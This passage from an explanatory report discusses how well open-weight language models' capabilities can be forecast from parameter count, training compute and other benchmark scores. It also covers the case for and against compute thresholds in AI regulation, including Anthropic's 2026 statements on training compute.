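| Kimi K2.5 | 1T | 47 |

GLM-5.1 had the highest score of the open-weight models at the time, at 51. Within Qwen3.5, the 397B model scored only 3 points higher than the 27B model, though it uses fewer parameters per token.

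The newest large models are harder to rank. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives that model a score of 55 in October, but the index had changed by then, so the score can't be compared with those from April. The firm's Progress Index is meant for comparisons over time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on that index and Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model, scored 368. Qwen3.8 27B has roughly a hundredth of Kimi's parameters but trails it by only slightly more than Kimi trails Claude Fable 5.2.

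## How well can capability be forecast from size?

Size roughly predicts how well a typical new model will do, but it is a poor predictor for the best small models. For a reasoning model with 30B parameters, the line fitted to IMO-AnswerBench scores predicts a score of about 60, with a 95% range from 42 to 77. A model's score on one similar test is a much better predictor than its size.

Different forecasts need different evidence. Regressions across many models help predict the score of a typical new model of known size. Predicting the best score that any model of that size will reach by a certain date requires data on the top few per cent of models and how fast they are improving. For predicting the size that a given score will require, the most direct evidence is pairs of older and newer models with matching scores. Evidence for one forecast can mislead in another. For example, the score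 of the next 3B model is hard to predict from VibeThinker-3B, as is the next record from the average 3B model.

### The score of a typical model

For a 30B model, the line gives 39.3 + 13.8 × log₁₀(30), or 59.7. The 95% range for a single new model is

forecast ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here x is the logarithm of the model's size, s is the typical prediction error of 8.2 points, n is the number of models (20), and t is 2.10, the multiplier for a 95% range with 18 degrees of freedom. The square root is 1.025, so the range extends 17.7 points above and below the prediction. The bottom of the range is below Qwen3.5-4B's score, and the top is within a point of DeepSeek V3.2's.

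The forecast range is wide even with an R² of 0.71 because its width is roughly proportional to √(1 − R²). Without size, the same 20 scores would give a forecast of 61.3, plus or minus 32 points, so knowing the size removes a little under half of the uncertainty. A forecast to within 5 points would need an R² of about 0.98. Adding more models would hardly narrow the range, because nearly all of it comes from the scatter around the regression line. Even if we knew the line exactly, the range would be plus or minus 16 points.

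Knowing whether a model has been tuned for reasoning can't narrow this range, since all 20 models have been. But a forecaster who ignored reasoning tuning would make very large errors on other models, since long reasoning before answering alone adds more than 50 points to Qwen3-32B's score on AIME 2025.

Release date adds little to the forecast in this sample. Adding a yes-or-no variable for release in 2026 to the regression does not reduce the typical miss. Newer models score 1.9 points higher at a given size, with a standard error of 4.4. A finer measure of date might do better, since DeepSeek R1 0528 and DeepSeek V3.2 are the same size and came out about half a year apart, but their scores differ by 17.5 points. The 20 models also span only about a year, and date matters a great deal over longer periods. Li found that scores on GPQA Diamond rose 2 points a month at a fixed size. A line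 fitted to models from 2025 and 2026 will probably be too low for a 30B model that comes out in late 2027.

It is hard to say how far too low a forecast will be, because the pace of progress changes. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the organisation's index of general capability began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. A forecaster who had estimated the effect of release date from earlier models would have missed this acceleration.

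### The best score by a given date

The best score depends on how many models people train as well as on how good a typical one is. Suppose 3B reasoning models scatter around the line's prediction of 45.9 in a bell curve, with the same spread of 8.2 points. The best of ten would then score about 59 on average, the best of 100 about 66 and the best of 1,000 about 72. VibeThinker-3B scored 76.4. Its training recipe was probably better than any in the sample, and a bell curve around the old line doesn't account for such improvements.

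In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the top of the range directly, using about 7,000 open-weight models from 2022 to 2026. For each level of pretraining compute, which they used instead of parameter count, they estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models do not exceed. Their curve is S-shaped in the logarithm of compute, with a floor and a ceiling. The fit penalises a point above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up until only about 2% of models lie above it.

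To test the curve's forecasts, the researchers fitted it to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models under the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The average error across all six was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat ceiling that ignores compute. These tests extended only about three months ahead, although the curves also remained fairly accurate for 2,400 other models from April 2024 to March 2026.

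Mathematics was the main exception. On the hardest level of MATH, new models kept beating the curve. The researchers also estimated the 98% boundary for a 13B model at the start and end of their data:

| Benchmark | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 5 | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

If the formula uses natural logarithms, doubling the size from 13B to 26B would now raise the boundary by about 2 points on MATH and 8 on MMLU-Pro. Forecasts of the best small model's score are therefore least reliable on mathematics, where the boundary has moved most, although it has little room left to move on MATH, which is an old test.

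On MATH, Zhang and colleagues saw the boundary advance mainly at high levels of compute, with little sign of improvement at low levels. This seems to contradict the rapid rise described above, but the likely explanation is that small models now take a lot of compute to train. Training a 4B model on 36 trillion tokens, the amount used for Qwen3, takes about 8.6×10^23 operations, more than the 5.5×10^23 or so it took to train the 65B version of the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens.

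### The size that a given score will require

The IMO-AnswerBench line gives a very weak forecast of a model's size from its score. A score of 70 implies about 170B parameters, but the 17.7-point range corresponds to a factor of about 19 in size in either direction, so the 95% range runs from 9B to over 3,000B.

Trends in matched pairs give better forecasts over short periods. The Densing Law estimates that the required size halves every 3.3 months, while a rough conversion of Ho and colleagues' compute estimate gives 5.7 months. At these rates, a score that needs 30B parameters today would need 2.4B or 7B in a year. In two years it would need 0.2B or 1.6B, an eightfold difference. Neither trend can continue forever, and neither applies to factual recall.

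### Forecasts from other scores

Other measurements of the same model can improve on all of this. The score that a model got on one mathematics contest already reflects its data, its post-training and its size. Eighteen of the 20 models in the IMO-AnswerBench regression also have a score for HMMT 2025 in Xu and colleagues' tables, which allows a direct comparison:

| Inputs | R² | Typical miss | Forecast for VibeThinker-3B |
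|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 0.74 | 8.1 | 45.2 |
| HMMT 2025 score | 0.89 | 5.4 | 74.3 |
| Both | 0.90 | 5.2 | 67.9 |

A line fitted to other models predicts VibeThinker-3B's score of 76.4 from its HMMT score to within about 2 points. Adding parameter count barely improves the forecasts in general and makes this one worse. The method only works for models that have already been trained and tested on HMMT. The two tests are also very similar, so HMMT scores would predict performance on medical questions less accurately.

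Researchers have developed this idea into a way of forecasting the capability of models that do not exist yet. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Owen (2024) began with a simpler method, fitting an S-shaped curve to benchmark scores with training compute as the only measure of scale. This method treats models with equal compute alike, whoever trained them.

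Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, put a small set of general capabilities between compute and score. The method has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of many existing models on many benchmarks. The study used 77 open models from 21 families.
2. Find a few weighted sums of the scores that capture most of the differences between models. This is principal component analysis, and the sums serve as the measures of capability.
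3. Within each family, fit a straight line from the logarithm of training compute to each capability. Some families get more capability from the same compute than others.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve from the capabilities to the score on the benchmark of interest. All families share this curve.

To forecast the score of a larger model in a family, researchers extend the family's line to the planned compute and read the score off the shared curve. The method uses 77 existing models, so it requires no new training, and data from every family help determine the curve. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that such scaling laws predict scores more accurately than laws based on compute or parameter count alone.

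A new family is hard to forecast because its line is unknown. In *Sloth*, Polo and colleagues (2024) aim to predict many benchmarks across families. They describe a version of Ruan and colleagues' method in which a family can have its own starting level, or its own starting level and slope. If the slope is shared, one tested model is enough to place a new family's line, but a separate slope requires at least two, and two noisy scores can give a very misleading slope.

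Both studies date from 2024, before DeepSeek-R1 and the open-weight reasoning models that followed it. Reasoning tuning raises scores so much, with little change in pretraining compute, that a forecaster today would have to treat tuned and untuned versions of a model as separate families. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) models differences between families statistically and gives a margin of uncertainty for each prediction.

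Reasoning-tuned families are hard to extrapolate because they have few members. A straight line fitted to the log-odds of the AIME 2025 scores for the three smallest Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 4B, predicts a score of 96 at 32B, but the actual score is 72.9. The same method applied to the 2B, 4B and 9B Qwen3.5 models predicts 98 for the 27B model on HMMT February 2025. That model actually scores 92.0, so its error rate is four times the predicted rate.

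*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) offers a partial remedy, which is to give each model the problem along with a reference solution that has been partly hidden or cut short. Small models that would otherwise fail nearly every problem then produce informative scores. Forecasts based on these scores predicted the largest model's performance better than a plain S-shaped curve in 17 of 19 comparisons, which covered both pretrained and post-trained families. This shows that hints help, but forecasts that beat a poor baseline can still be far off.

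*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed curve with a neural network, trained on records of open models' training runs, that predicts how a partly finished run will continue. Across 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped scaling laws, and it also worked on model families absent from its training data. The accuracy is impressive, but extending a run already under way is much easier than predicting a model's performance from its specification.

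A forecast can also leave out size. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicts a leading model's user-preference rating from its release date, then predicts its benchmark scores from that rating. This may be the only practical approach for closed models, whose sizes are secret.

### Later training of released weights

All these methods forecast the capability of a finished model. But anyone can train an open-weight model further, so its size and scores at release do not determine what it will be able to do later.

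VibeThinker-3B shows how much post-training can improve a model without adding parameters. Sina Weibo released it in June 2026, 19 months after Alibaba released its base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. An evaluator who tested the base model in 2024 would have seen a small programming model, with no reason to expect that it could be trained to do olympiad mathematics. Most of the methods and teacher models that made this possible did not exist when Alibaba released the weights. Before VibeThinker-3B, post-training had added 70 points to the AIME 2025 score of VibeThinker-1.5B's base model.

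An open-weight model's test scores at release are something like a lower bound on its future abilities. The bound is loose because the developer may not have found the best prompts or allowed long enough answers.

The main objection is that such large gains depend on tasks where a program can check the answer. In support of this, Zhang and colleagues found that base models already score close to the best post-trained models with similar compute on knowledge-heavy tests such as MMLU-Pro. On mathematics and instruction following, base models fall far short, so later training has much more to add. Li's finding that recall at a fixed size has hardly improved since 2023 also supports the objection. VibeThinker-3B does very well on instruction following too, scoring 93.4 on the IFEval test against 92.6 for DeepSeek V3.2, but this is consistent with the objection because programs can also check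 those instructions.

The objection seems right about facts, but it offers limited reassurance about risk, because some of the abilities that worry governments most are of the kind that post-training improves. Programming is checkable, and Xu and colleagues report that VibeThinker-3B scores 80.2 on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, where DeepSeek V3.2 scores 80.8. Whether an attack on a computer system has worked is often checkable too. However, contest programming is very different from hacking, and the hardest coding test still shows a clear gap between small and large models.

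### Why laws use training compute

Governments need a way to decide which models to regulate before anyone has tested them. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Parameter count would be a worse basis for such a rule. It ignores training data, so a 70B model trained on 1 trillion tokens would be treated the same as one trained on 20 trillion. It is also ambiguous for MoE models, because it could mean total parameters or only those in use. A limit of 100B total parameters would cover GPT-OSS-120B but exempt Qwen3.5-27B, which scores 9 points higher on Artificial Analysis' general index. Training compute depends on both the amount of data and the number of parameters in use. A developer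 can calculate it before training starts, and an inspector can compare the figure with the chips and electricity used.

Compute still doesn't account for most of what this section has described, including better methods, the use of teacher models and longer answers. Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 show how much these factors matter at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) in response to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that laboratories set shared limits based largely on pretraining loss. Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He argues that algorithmic progress has been so fast that a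 developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run.

Kaplan also compares pretraining loss with the AECI, Anthropic's internal index of general capability. These figures come from 机器之心:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
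| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the two companies measure loss on different text, so only comparisons within a company make sense. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but differ by 15.5 points in capability. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points below it, so a limit on how low loss may go would have stopped the weaker model first. Extra parameters help mainly by lowering the loss, so large gains without a lower loss are, if anything, a stronger argument against using parameter count to forecast capability than against using compute.

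Kaplan adds that a limit on pretraining could lead laboratories to use much heavier reinforcement learning on a smaller base model, which he thinks could be more dangerous. A limit on parameter count would encourage the same approach.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, thinks a regulatory threshold of 10^26 training FLOPs can miss capable models if used on its own. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

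On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute, because a dangerous model might need less compute than the agreements' designers assumed. Vladimir Nesov correctly replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, not all, and added that the strongest may well have used more than 10^26. Nesov guesses that one of them took 3×10^26. If recent methods have cut the compute needed to a third, reproducing that model would still take about 10^26. These figures are an outsider's estimates.

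There is still a good case for keeping compute thresholds. They are used to select models for closer examination, which requires less accuracy than ranking them. Zhang and colleagues found that the best post-trained scores rise steadily with compute, even though individual base models often don't follow this trend. Compute is also harder to disguise than a test score, which a developer can lower by leaving out good prompts or tools. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

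But a fixed threshold goes out of date. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 1.7×10^25 in a year and 2.8×10^24 in two. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would offset about 15 months of progress. The sixfold estimate is very uncertain, so regular review makes more sense than a schedule fixed in advance. McCandlish and Kaplan both want regulators to also consider measured capabilities and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

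A compute threshold low enough to cover a model like VibeThinker-3B would be unworkable because it would also cover a great many ordinary models. Even with 36 trillion tokens, training a 3B model takes only about 6.5×10^23 operations, a fifteenth of the EU's threshold. Regulators concerned about a specific ability in small models would have to test for it directly, and test again when someone trains the weights further.
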